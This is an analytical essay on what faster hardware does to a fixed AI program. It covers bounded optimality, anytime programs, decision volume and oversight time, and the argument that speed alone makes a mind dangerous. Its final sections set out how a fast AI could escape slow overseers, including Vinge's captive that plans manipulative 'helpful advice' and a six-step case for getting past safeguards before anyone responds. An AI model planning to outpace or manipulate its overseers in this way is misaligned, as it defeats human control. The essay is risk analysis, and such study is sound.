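# Faster Hardware or More Thought per Decision: What Extra Computing Power Does to a Fixed Program

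## Two things extra computing power can do for a fixed program

A program can behave differently on a faster machine even if nobody changes it. It may do the same computation in less time, so the same answers come sooner or more often. Or it may use the extra power to do more computation before each answer, which can change the answers. Arguments about the dangers of fast AI systems depend heavily on whether speed brings better answers or only quicker ones.

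A company might use a language model to approve or block outgoing payments. A *token* is the chunk of text, often a short word or a piece of one, that a language model reads or writes in one step. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and needs 2,000 tokens of working before each decision, a decision takes 40 seconds. On hardware ten times faster, the model would write 500 tokens a second. It could then make the same decision in 4 seconds, or ten such decisions in a row in 40 seconds. Alternatively, it could use the full 40 seconds to write 20,000 tokens of working on a single payment.

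The figures are realistic. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tells developers that its models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning on a problem. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, a news item about a large Chinese model, lists an output speed of 78.1 tokens a second.

### What changes and what stays the same

The *program* in this example is the model's trained weights, which are the numbers that training produced, together with the instructions for running them. Its *policy* is the rule that determines which action it chooses for each input once it has finished computing, such as blocking one invoice and approving another. Language models usually choose with some randomness, in which case the policy gives the odds of each action. *Latency* is the time between receiving an input and acting on it, here 40 seconds. A *speed-up* runs the same computation in less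 time and leaves the policy unchanged, so a model that answers in 4 seconds instead of 40 still blocks and approves the same payments.

A policy, defined this way, leaves out time, which matters if a payment is due in ten seconds. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian therefore use a separate term, the *agent function*, for what a program running on a particular machine does at each moment, including when it does nothing because it is still computing. They point out that the action that follows an input may be a response to a much earlier one. The slow payment model outputs nothing for 40 seconds and the fast one for 4, so the same policy produces two different agent functions.

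*Deliberation* is the computation a program uses on one decision before acting. When the model uses 20,000 tokens on an invoice instead of 2,000, its policy may change even though its weights don't. For example, it might find a mismatch in the supplier's bank details and block a payment it would otherwise have approved.

The company could instead have bought nine more of the old machines. It would have ten *parallel copies*, several instances of the same program running at once. Together they write 500 tokens a second and clear ten payments in 40 seconds, just as the fast machine does. But each payment still takes 40 seconds, and extra copies don't help when each decision depends on the outcome of the last. A chain of ten such decisions takes 400 seconds with any number of copies, compared with 40 seconds on the fast machine.

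Operators trade total output against latency on a single chip. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processors for language models, describes a chip that serves sixteen agents (models that act through software tools) at once. It writes more tokens per second in total than when it serves one agent, but each agent's turn takes longer. "Ten times the computing power" is therefore ambiguous, because it can mean ten times the total output with no reduction in latency.

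The trade-off comes down to one line of arithmetic:

tokens per second = decisions per second × tokens per decision

With 500 tokens a second, the company can choose any point in between, such as 4,000 tokens per payment and five payments every 40 seconds. Such mixed cases are probably the most common in practice, and they make it hard to tell afterwards which use of the extra power produced a given result.

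Faster hardware also shortens only the time the model spends computing. *Timely Machine* (2026) divides an agent's task time into the time the model spends generating text and the time its tools take to respond. If the payment model spends 40 seconds generating text and 10 seconds waiting for a supplier database, running the model ten times faster cuts the whole decision from 50 seconds to 14, a speed-up of about three and a half times.

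### Who or what decides where the power goes

The effect of faster hardware depends largely on the program's stopping rule. If the payment model stops when its working reaches a conclusion, after about 2,000 tokens, faster hardware only makes it answer sooner. But if it is instructed to work for 40 seconds and then answer, it produces 20,000 tokens of working on the faster machine, and its policy may change even though the program is the same.

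Language models mostly follow a rule of the first kind, because they have no internal clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested how far users can override this rule. They removed the time limits from 222 tasks and asked three AI agents to work on each task for three different stated periods, in separate runs. When they asked for 16 times more time, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ran only 1.9 times longer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 5.0 times longer, and its GPT-6 Astra 12.1 times longer. Even a program that runs longer may leave the extra time unused. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep.

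Training can build an assumption about speed into a program's rule for when to stop reasoning. In a toy experiment in *Engagement Process* (2026), an agent chose among modes of reasoning, with slower modes giving more accurate answers. One version was trained in a simulation where reasoning took no time. It picked the slowest mode in over 93% of episodes, and when the clock ran during its reasoning, it missed the deadline in 79% of episodes. Another version, trained with the clock running, picked the slowest mode 21.2% of the time and missed no deadlines. The first version's preference for the slowest mode would presumably do no harm on a machine fast enough to finish that mode before the deadline.

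Some stopping rules fail outright. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, reasoned endlessly on a fair number of prompts and never answered. The testers imposed a limit of 32,000 tokens, which the report calls generous but arbitrary. Without that limit, faster hardware would only let such a model produce more text without reaching an answer.

A limit of this sort turns the program's policy into a *bounded policy*, one with a cap on computation per decision. A faster machine does not improve the choices of such a policy. If the designer of the payment model caps its working at 2,000 tokens, for example, faster hardware only produces an answer sooner. The cap has to be on computation, because a cap in seconds allows more computation as the machine gets faster. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues,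 2025) uses a similar contrast in its experiments, between "reactive" agents, whose reasoning is bounded so that they respond quickly, and "planning" agents, which may reason at length. A bounded policy can still make good choices, since 2,000 tokens may be enough for most invoices.

Users of commercial services can often set a level of reasoning effort as well, though this setting is looser than a cap. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes it as soft guidance within which the model determines how much to reason on each request. Changing the setting doesn't change the weights but may change the policy, so comparing a slow machine with a fast one isolates the effect of speed only if the effort setting and the caps stay the same.

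### Harm per decision, number of decisions, time to intervene

Three quantities help show how extra computing power affects risk: the average harm per decision, the number of decisions, and the time other people have to notice a bad decision and intervene.

Car safety engineers use a similar scheme. They rate a hazard by how severe the injury would be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how well the people involved can still prevent the harm. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the international standard for the safety of car electronics, calls this last factor controllability and defines it by "the timely reactions of the persons involved".

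*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the idea into a formula for AI agents. Expected harm is roughly the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius" (the accounts, records or money the action can reach). The probability accumulates from a small hazard at each step. Severity is the size of the damage times (1 − ψ), where ψ is the chance that someone detects the problem in time and can then repair it.

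In the payment model, the slow machine makes 90 decisions an hour and the fast one up to 900. If one decision in 10,000 is badly wrong and errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad error in *n* decisions is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. That is 0.9% an hour on the slow machine and 8.6% on the fast one at 900 decisions an hour. With a constant error rate per decision, the chance therefore grows slightly slower than in proportion to the number of decisions, although the finance paper describes this kind of growth as faster than proportional.

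That calculation's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. A forged invoice that fools a fixed policy once will tend to fool it again, so the damage depends on how long the error runs before anyone notices. If the accounts department notices after ten minutes, the slow machine has had time to make 15 bad payments and the fast one 150. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) makes the same point about agents in general. Failures may compound over several actions before anyone detects them, which raises both the chance that a failure does harm and the amount of harm.

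The uses of extra power touch these quantities differently.

| Use of the tenfold power | Harm per decision | Number of decisions | Time to notice and intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same decision in 4 seconds, then wait | Same policy, same errors | Unchanged | 4 seconds from input to action, down from 40 |
| Ten decisions in a row in 40 seconds | Same policy, same errors | Ten times as many | 4 seconds before the next decision |
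| Ten parallel copies at the old speed | Same policy, same errors | Ten times as many | 40 seconds each, but ten arrive together |
| 20,000 tokens on one decision | May fall or rise | Unchanged | Unchanged at 40 seconds |

A speed-up and a set of parallel copies yield nearly the same number of decisions, as the table shows, but they differ in how well people can oversee them. If a clerk needs 30 seconds to check a proposed payment, one clerk can keep up with the slow machine, and ten clerks can keep up with ten copies of it. But when a fast machine makes a chain of decisions that each depend on the last, no number of clerks can check each one before the next begins unless the model waits for them, and then the company loses most of the speed it paid for. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) discusses this loss of speed and a harder problem, which is that switching an agent off or rolling back its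 work may come too late if its actions are irreversible.

"Same policy, same errors" also needs a qualification. The automation-risk framework assumes that the chance of failure does not depend on how far a firm automates, with the caveat that this may not hold when a higher volume of decisions exposes the system to failures that did not appear at a lower volume. The payment model might meet a strange invoice format once a year at 90 decisions an hour and about once a month at 900.

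In other tasks, the situation keeps changing while the program computes, so an answer that would have been right is wrong if it comes too late. Faster hardware improves results in these tasks without improving the policy. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) raised a model's pass rate just by slowing down its environment. Speed can therefore make a program safer, if its task is to stop a fraudulent transfer before it leaves the bank, or more harmful, if it is working for the fraudster.

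More deliberation mainly affects the harm per decision, and whether that harm rises or falls depends on what the program is used for. Better choices mean fewer mistaken payments when a company runs the model, but more convincing forged invoices when a criminal runs it. Extra thinking can also backfire if it takes extra time, because a better choice is worth little once the chance to carry it out has shrunk, as *Realtime-Bench* (2026) found with tasks that kept changing while the model reasoned.

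### Whether speed alone is dangerous

Some writers hold that enough speed would make even an ordinary mind dangerous, because it could do years of planning in what its opponents experience as an afternoon. Others answer that a limited mind stays limited however fast it runs, and that the power that seems to come from speed really comes from longer thought. The question is how much risk a speed-up adds when there is a limit to how good each decision can be.

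In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) expressed both intuitions in one paragraph. He asked readers to imagine being locked in at home by masters who think a million times more slowly, and had little doubt that the captive would find a way out. He then asked whether a thousand years of a dog's mental life, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) put a similar pair of questions to a mailing list in *Genius dogs*, and later called a fast human-like mind a "speed superintelligence".

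Thought experiments like these are one kind of evidence. Another is the theory of agents with limited computation, which can establish what a faster machine can change in a fixed program. Engineers who serve AI models at different speeds have some evidence on whether the faster version is still the same model. Researchers also run controlled experiments in which they hold the weights fixed and vary the clock, the amount of thinking or the number of attempts. Finally, fast programs have already been used in financial markets, software work and cyberattacks, where people have had to deal with decisions made faster than they could check them.

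## What a faster machine does to a program, in theory

Classical theories of rational choice ignored the time and effort that thinking takes. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should take them into account. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a paper that dates from 1987, Horvitz (2013) used the term *bounded optimality* for a system that picks whichever of its reasoning methods has the highest expected value after subtracting the losses from delay. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian gave the term a mathematical definition, in which the best program depends on the machine that runs it. Researchers can therefore use their framework to work out what happens when only the machine changes.

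### Programs, machines and agent functions

The theory divides time into short steps. At each step the agent receives an input and outputs an action. A machine, M, runs a program, *l*, but can carry out only a finite number of instructions per step, so the program often hasn't reached a decision when the step ends. In that case the agent does nothing or repeats its previous action.

The agent function, written Agent(*l*, M), specifies an action for every possible history of inputs. It depends on both the program *l* and the machine M. The agent functions that some program can produce on M form a set called Feasible(M), which is much smaller than the set a computer could produce with unlimited time. For example, a chess program that searches every line to the end of the game would find the best move, but Russell and Subramanian remark that it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

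To compare programs, the designer needs an environment, E, and a utility function, U, which gives a score to everything that happens. The value of a program is the score of the history it produces:

V(*l*, M, E) = U(the history that Agent(*l*, M) produces in E)

If the designer doesn't know which environment the program will face, V is the average over the possible environments. A program is bounded-optimal for M if no other program that runs on M has a higher value. Such a program always exists. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, so one of them, or several that tie, must have the highest value.

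The machine kM is M running k times faster. As in the payment example, a program that always runs its computation to the end keeps its policy on kM but gets a new agent function, Agent(*l*, kM), in which actions come sooner and respond to more recent inputs. Since V depends on the agent function, a program can become much more valuable, or much more dangerous, without any change in its policy.

### Sooner actions and fresher inputs

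Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, separate these two effects. They measure a slow agent's loss relative to an agent that acts perfectly at every step, and split that loss into parts. One part comes from learning and doesn't apply to a fixed program. *Inaction* loss occurs when the world changes before the program has produced an action, so some default behavior takes its place. *Delay* loss occurs because the program's action responds to an old input.

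Suppose the world changes once a second and a program needs 40 seconds per decision. The default behavior then fills 39 of every 40 steps. On a machine ten times faster, the program decides in 4 seconds and acts ten times as often, but the default still fills three of every four steps. The program needs a fortyfold speed-up to act at every step.

Delay loss depends on how predictable the world is. If the world takes its most likely course with probability p at each step, the chance that it has left that course after n steps is 1 − pⁿ. In the worst case, the loss per action is at least proportional to this chance. With p = 0.99, the chance is 33% after 40 steps and 4% after 4 steps. In a fully predictable world, the chance is zero, and a slow program can plan for the state the world will be in when its action arrives.

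A faster machine reduces both losses, while parallel copies reduce only inaction. Riemer and colleagues prove that enough copies with staggered starting times can eliminate inaction entirely. In the example, forty copies that start one second apart would produce an action every second, but each action would still respond to an input 40 seconds old. The researchers used this method to play real-time Game Boy games, including Pokémon and Tetris, with far larger models than earlier approaches allowed, but a less predictable world would limit how slow a model could be.

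### Three rules and a random deadline

Russell and Subramanian illustrate their theory with very simple programs. Each consists of one or more rules that run in a fixed order. A rule has a running time and a quality, which is the average reward for following its recommendation. When a deadline arrives, the agent follows the best rule it has finished. If it hasn't finished any, it earns nothing.

Their example has three rules:

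- r1 has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds.
- r2 has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds.
- r3 has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, and the agent doesn't know when it will come.

On M, a program that consists of r1 alone meets the deadline 80% of the time, so its value is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. On 4M, which is four times faster, r1 takes half a second and meets the deadline 95% of the time. The program's value rises to 0.19, and no machine can raise it above 0.2.

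The program that runs all three rules in order finishes them after 2, 7 and 14 seconds on M. The agent follows r1 if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, and r2 if it falls later. The program never finishes r3 in time. The value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. On 4M the rules finish after 0.5, 1.75 and 3.5 seconds, and the value is 0.125 × 0.2 + 0.175 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.5675.

The same method gives the value of the other programs:

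| Program | Value on M | Value on 4M | Limit at unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| r2 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.5 |
| r3 | 0.21 | 0.5775 | 0.7 |
| r1, then r2 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.5 |
| r2, then r3 | 0.25 | 0.5775 | 0.7 |
| r1, then r2, then r3 | 0.25 | 0.5675 | 0.7 |

The program with all three rules is a small *anytime program*. It has a usable answer as soon as it finishes r1, and the answer gets better while time remains. Dean and Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithms" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). They imagined a robot that has to classify objects on a conveyor belt before each one reaches the end. The longer the robot analyzes an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but the available time varies, and the belt may speed up. They described each decision procedure by its performance profile, a curve that shows how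 good the answer is after a given amount of computing time. Some curves rise steadily and then flatten, while others are zero until the computation finishes and constant afterwards.

A faster machine compresses this curve in time without making it any higher. An anytime program benefits because it gets further along the curve before the deadline, so the speed-up works as extra deliberation. If the deadline is 6 seconds, the three-rule program follows r1 on the slow machine and r3 on the fast one, so it may take a different action in the same situation.

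The single rule r3 gains even more, although it runs the same computation and recommends the same action on both machines. It finishes in time in only 30% of cases on M, compared with 82.5% on 4M, so its value rises from 0.21 to 0.5775. A program can therefore gain a lot from speed even if its computation is capped. The program r1 gains little because it already finishes in time in most cases on M. In this example, a speed-up can add at most q × t/10 to the value of a single rule with quality q and running time t seconds, which is 0.04 for r1 and 0.49 for r3.

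In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) built agents that use both kinds of program to play real-time versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake. A fast "reflex" network supplies a move for every frame. Meanwhile, a slower planner simulates possible continuations to find a better move, and a third component chooses whether to plan for one, two, three or four frames. A frame lasts about 110 milliseconds on the graphics processor they used, and the reflex takes only about 2 milliseconds, so faster hardware would barely help it. The planner runs 32 simulations per frame and could run about 320 on a processor ten times faster, if the designers allowed it.

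### The best program depends on the machine

On M, running r1 and then r2 is as good as any other program. On 4M it scores 0.4375, while r3 alone, which was not among the best programs on M, scores 0.5775. r3 matches r2 on a machine only 20% faster than M and beats it on any machine faster than that.

The program that runs r2 and then r3 is among the best on M and on every faster machine. A designer who expects better hardware could choose it from the start, even though r3 never finishes in time on M. But it is a poor choice for a slower machine. At half the speed of M, r2 takes the full 10 seconds, so the program earns nothing, and the best choice is r1, with a value of 0.12.

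Horvitz described the same kind of reversal in an intensive-care unit. A computer estimates the probability that a patient has a certain condition, using either a slow method that eventually becomes precise or a rougher one that improves quickly at first. Initially the slow method is better, even though the patient's symptoms are already changing quickly. If the patient suddenly shows critical signs of a lack of oxygen, each second of delay does more harm, and the rough method becomes the better choice. Faster hardware would relax the time pressure and so favor the slow method. Experiments with language models show similar reversals. In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), a reasoning model beat a faster model in most games while the clock was paused but scored far lower when the clock ran.

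A program's score on one machine can therefore be a poor guide to its score on another. Two programs with equal scores on M may respond very differently to a speed-up. For example, r2 alone and the three-rule program both score 0.25 on M, but the three-rule program is ahead by 0.13 on 4M. To predict this difference, a tester would need to know what the programs do with extra time, which the tester can't learn from their scores on M.

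### Programs that only need a faster machine

Bounded optimality is a strict standard, since a program can lose the title if somebody finds a slightly quicker way to do one calculation. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser one, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. In its simplest form, a program *l* meets this standard if there is some number k such that, for every rival program *l*′,

V(*l*, kM, E) ≥ V(*l*′, M, E)

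The program would match the best program for M if it ran on a machine k times faster. Russell and Subramanian say such a program is "basically along the right lines". They also give a worst-case version, which compares the lowest value each program reaches across environments of a given complexity. This version applies only above some level of complexity. Either version means little if k is enormous.

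In the three-rule example, r3 meets the standard easily. It scores 0.21 on M, below the best value of 0.25, but would reach that value on a machine 9% faster. r1 fails for every k, because it can never exceed 0.2. The definition thus separates programs that only need more time from those that would fall short at any speed. This makes the intuition about Vinge's dog precise. If the dog's mind is like r1, running it faster will never produce human insight. The definition doesn't settle whether real minds, or real AI systems, are more like r1 or r3.

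The definition speeds up the machine by k. In the ordinary theory of algorithms, this is equivalent to letting the program run k times longer, because only the total number of operations matters. Russell and Subramanian explain in a footnote that the two are not equivalent here, because their programs control their own running time and trade it off against the quality of the answer. The environment also keeps changing while a program runs, so a program that takes four times as long on M may miss a deadline that it would meet on 4M. Slowing down the whole environment by k would have the same effect as a faster machine, but Russell and Subramanian call this a less realistic version of the same idea. Slowing the environment is practical in a simulation, and the Gym-Anything-RT experiment raised a model's pass rate this way.

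Under the looser standard, a designer can build a single program that suits every kind of time pressure. The designer takes the best programs for deadlines of 1 second, 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, and runs them one after another as a *universal program*. For the three rules, the first of these programs does nothing, the second and third run r1, and the fourth runs r3. On 4M, the universal program finishes r1 after half a second and r3 after 2.75 seconds. At every moment it has an answer at least as good as that of the best program for M, which finishes r1 after 2 seconds and r2 after 7. Its value is 0.5525 on 4M but 0.16 on M, where it finishes r3 a second after the last possible deadline.

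A fourfold speed-up is also enough in general, provided the component programs are the best for their deadlines. Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020), in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, explain why the number is four. Suppose a program must know its time limit in advance and may produce nothing useful if someone interrupts it early. To make it safe to interrupt, an operator can run it repeatedly with limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes. If the 8-second run is about to finish, almost 15 seconds have passed and the longest completed run is 4 seconds. As the runs get longer, the ratio of elapsed time to the longest completed run approaches 4. If each run is *a* times as long as the one before, the limiting ratio is a²/(a − 1), which is lowest at a = 2. No other schedule has a lower worst-case ratio.

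In the worst case, three quarters of the computing time goes to shorter runs or to a run that is interrupted before it finishes. Angelopoulos and Kamali show that a scheduler with a correct prediction of the interruption time needs a machine only twice as fast, and one at most four times as fast if the prediction is wrong. A designer can therefore use much of a speed-up to make a program reliable under unpredictable deadlines, without improving its best answers.

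Russell and Subramanian speculate that designs meeting the looser standard will stay suitable over a fairly wide range of machine speeds. They exclude machines so small that a slight change in speed calls for a different design, and machines so powerful that they can compute perfect decisions in time. The machine in the three-rule example is of the first kind, since a 20% change in its speed is enough to change which programs are best.

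### Speed used to look further ahead

The three rules have fixed qualities, so they can't show how much better a program's answers become if it keeps using extra speed to think. Search provides a simple model. Suppose a program plans by considering every sequence of future steps, with *b* options at each step. Looking *d* steps ahead means examining about bᵈ sequences. A machine k times faster can examine k times as many in the same time, which lets the program look further ahead by

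log k / log b

steps. With b = 6, a machine twice as fast adds 0.4 steps and a machine ten times as fast adds 1.3. A thousandfold speed-up adds about 3.9 steps, and a millionfold speed-up about 7.7.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. With a thousandfold speed-up, a program that examined all of them would look only 1.9 moves further ahead, counting each player's moves separately. Chess programs skip many lines that can't affect the result, which at best reduces the effective number of options per position to about the square root of 35, or roughly 6. The same speed-up then adds the 3.9 moves given above.

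When a capped program uses extra speed to make more decisions, the number of decisions grows in proportion to the speed rather than with its logarithm. If the payment model from the earlier example ran a thousand times faster with the same cap, it could make 90,000 decisions an hour instead of 90, provided there were enough payments to process. At a rate of one bad error per 10,000 decisions, it would go from one bad error every four and a half days to nine an hour. The same speed-up would let a planning program with six options per step look four more steps ahead.

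Four more steps may be worth very little, or they may reveal a forced win. Muppidi and colleagues cite earlier work in which shallow search was often enough and the benefit of further search varied sharply from one situation to another. The formula is also very sensitive to *b*. Russell points out that human chess players seem to consider only a few dozen lines, while a computer can examine billions. If a program ignores unpromising options so well that it effectively has 1.5 per step, a thousandfold speed-up adds 17 steps. So a program that chooses well which options to examine gets more out of a faster machine, and its advantage over a less selective program may grow with speed.

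Many tasks aren't searches of this kind either. If the work grows in proportion to the size of the task, as when a program checks a list of files one by one, a machine a thousand times faster can handle a list a thousand times longer in the same time. If the work grows with the square of the size, it can handle a task about 32 times larger. The gain shrinks to a few steps only when each further step multiplies the work.

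Extra time can greatly reduce a program's errors even as its accuracy curve flattens. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads handwritten zip codes and assumed that a neural network running for *t* seconds reads a fraction 1 − e^(−0.9t) of them correctly. Going from one second to four raises accuracy from 59% to 97%, which cuts the error rate from 41% to 2.7%, or about fifteenfold. The researchers chose this curve for convenience, and experiments are needed to show how much real programs gain from running longer.

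### Value to the designer and harm to others

The theory ranks programs by U, which Russell and Subramanian describe as external to both the agent and the environment. U defines the designer's problem, so a program that forges invoices can be bounded-optimal, and a faster machine that raises its value under U makes things worse for its victims. In the zip code example, a correctly sorted letter scores 1 and a misrouted letter scores 0. The harm to someone whose medical results go to the wrong city counts only if the designer includes it in U.

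The three-rule example can be extended to count harm. Suppose that quality is the chance of a correct answer, as it is for the zip code reader, and that a wrong answer harms somebody while giving no answer harms nobody. On M, r1 gives a wrong answer in 64% of cases. On 4M it does so in 76%, because it meets the deadline more often and four out of five of its answers are still wrong. For r3, wrong answers rise from 9% to 25%. For the anytime program, which has all three rules, they fall from 55% to 38%, because it can replace many of its poor early answers before the deadline. Under these assumptions, extra speed makes both fixed rules and the anytime program more valuable to their designer, but the fixed rules do more harm to other people and the anytime program does less.

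The result depends heavily on what happens when the program gives no answer. If failing to answer is the main danger, as it would be for a program that stops fraudulent transfers, a faster machine helps in all three cases. For example, r3 fails to answer 70% of the time on M but only 17.5% of the time on 4M.

These figures also hold only if the number of decisions stays the same, and it often won't. In the zip code simulation, the best program produced the most value per second when about six letters arrived each minute. An owner with a machine four times faster could feed it 24 letters a minute. Each letter would get the same amount of computation as before, so the same share would be misrouted, and four times as many letters would go to the wrong place each minute.

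## The argument that a fast mind is dangerous even if it is no wiser

The zip code reader never plans anything, even on a faster machine. Writers who worry about fast minds usually picture a program that can keep thinking about any problem, as a person can. Bostrom's *speed superintelligence* is one such system. Its ideas don't have to be better than a person's, but it has far more of them before anyone else can act.

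### A mind ten thousand times faster

Bostrom's simplest example of a fast mind, in *Superintelligence* (2014), is a brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to behave like the original. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Milan (2024) reproduces the passage in *On the potential of superfast minds*.

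To such a mind, the outside world would seem almost still. Bostrom writes that if a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation could watch it fall for several hours, and in that time could order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (For a cup that falls one meter, the figure is closer to 75 minutes.) But delivery would still take the usual time, so a replacement that came the next day would arrive after 27 years of the emulation's own time.

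Estimates of how fast such a mind could run differ widely. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) compare transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire only about a hundred times a second at their fastest. The ratio is at least ten million. They then suppose that a chip needs a thousand sequential transistor operations to match one neural spike, which would still make the chip 10,000 times faster. They offer this as an illustration of what physics allows, not as a prediction about any particular system.

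The comparison is a poor guide to actual AI systems. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post, calls the comparison sloppy because it ignores how a neural network runs on a chip. A language model needs billions of operations for each token, and at 50 to 80 tokens a second it writes perhaps 15 to 25 times as fast as a person speaks. The post recommends comparing total arithmetic operations per second, but that measure can't distinguish one fast mind from many slow ones. A contributor to *Good depictions of speed mismatches between advanced AI* uses the same comparison more cautiously, arguing that even if engineers are 100,000 times worse than the brain at running work in parallel, a ten-million-fold advantage in component speed leaves a hundredfold speed-up.

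The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the ten-million-fold figure to persuade people that AI is dangerous. In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, Critch explains that people often ask for a story of how AI could go wrong, think of a way to prevent that story, and stop worrying. Critch therefore starts with a slow-motion video of a train coming to a stop, in which the people look almost like statues. Viewers then imagine AI systems deciding and acting ten million times faster than people for a year, which is ten million years by the systems' own clock. Critch tried the argument on about 30 people, showed half of them the video, and thought that those who saw it spent much longer coming up with their own ideas of what could go wrong.

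In all these examples the speed stays fixed. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, discusses an older idea in which fast minds design faster machines. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years and human-level AI systems take over the design work. If each doubling takes two years of the designers' own time, the first takes two calendar years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The total approaches four years, after which the speed would in theory be infinite. Chalmers calls this a *speed explosion*. The laws of physics rule out infinite speed, but he thinks the process could still go far beyond human levels.

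Chalmers distinguishes a *speed explosion* from an *intelligence explosion*, in which each machine is more intelligent than the last and so better at designing its successor. Either could happen without the other. He also stipulates that a gain in speed alone doesn't count as a gain in intelligence.

### The steps of the argument

Put together, the case runs roughly as follows:

1. A program can do the intellectual work of a capable human.
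2. Its hardware lets it think many times faster than a human.
3. In any period of calendar time, it can therefore do many times as much thinking as a human opponent.
4. More thinking gives it better plans, more knowledge and more practice.
5. With these advantages it can get past the people and safeguards in its way before anyone responds.
6. If its aims conflict with people's aims, it is therefore dangerous, even though it has no better judgment than a human who had the same time to think.

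Proponents of this argument separately defend the claim that a program's aims would conflict with people's. The relevant steps here are from more thinking to better plans, and from better plans to success.

To support the second move, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that groups of people have often come to dominate others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who also had local allies and carried diseases to which the people they conquered had no immunity. The case shows that a small group can defeat a large one, but not how much of the victory came from better planning, let alone from faster thinking.

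### How speed turns into better decisions

Vinge imagines a person locked in at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. He expects the captive to spend years working out "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom once the masters followed it. Three years for the captive are about 95 seconds for the masters. In that time the captive can plan, remember which ideas failed, study the masters' habits and learn new subjects, all before sending a single message. The captive is like an anytime program, whose answers improve the longer it runs, and the masters' slowness gives the captive more time before an answer is due.

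Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge again links speed to better choices. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests changes on real generations. Humans can work through "what if" questions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expects machines that run such simulations even faster to bring a change as great as the one from animals to humans.

The captive has a lot of time to think but little contact with the world. If the masters take ten seconds to read a message and reply, the captive waits almost four months for each answer and gets about nine answers in three years. Whether nine exchanges are enough depends on how well the captive can predict the masters without testing its guesses. Vinge thought such a "weakly superhuman" mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, two weeks outside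 would be about 38,000 years for the captive.

At that rate, the dog in Vinge's other example would live its thousand years in under nine hours. Dogs remember and learn too, so if the dog still gains no human insight, memory and time aren't enough. The mind must also be able to turn more time into better answers. Vinge added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, but that would change the program.

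Bostrom's *Genius dogs* describes, half-jokingly, a way around this limit. An experimenter trains twenty poodles to carry out the basic operations of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each dog responds to a colored light by pushing with a paw. The experimenter then uploads the dogs' brains to an immense computer and gives them a virtual tape that holds the instructions and the results so far. Because bored dogs make mistakes, the majority decides each step, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. If the tape contains a program for general intelligence, or a simulation of a human genius's brain, the dogs together perform "amazing feats of genius".

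The poodles supply only the speed. The intelligence comes from the program on the tape, and the tape also provides the memory. By one common estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a dog needs one second per operation, the kennel takes 32 million years to simulate one second of a genius's thought, so the dogs would have to run 10¹⁵ times faster to keep up with an ordinary human. Speed can therefore replace intelligence in principle, provided the mind can follow instructions and somebody has written the right ones, but the speed required can be enormous.

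Bostrom later gave speed a more limited role in *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group guide to the book, he distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does human work faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence can do things that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't. Each form is directly suited to different tasks, but Bostrom thinks any of them could eventually create the other two, so in the long run all three could achieve the same things.

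A fast human-like mind could lead to something more intelligent than a human by doing the research needed to build it. Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion about emulations. Beyond a certain point, a more accurate emulation of a brain isn't more intelligent, but emulated researchers on fast hardware might find out much sooner how to build something that is. The danger would then come from the new program that the fast mind designed. If the original program can't do this research, just as a dog can't, running it faster won't lead to a more intelligent program this way.

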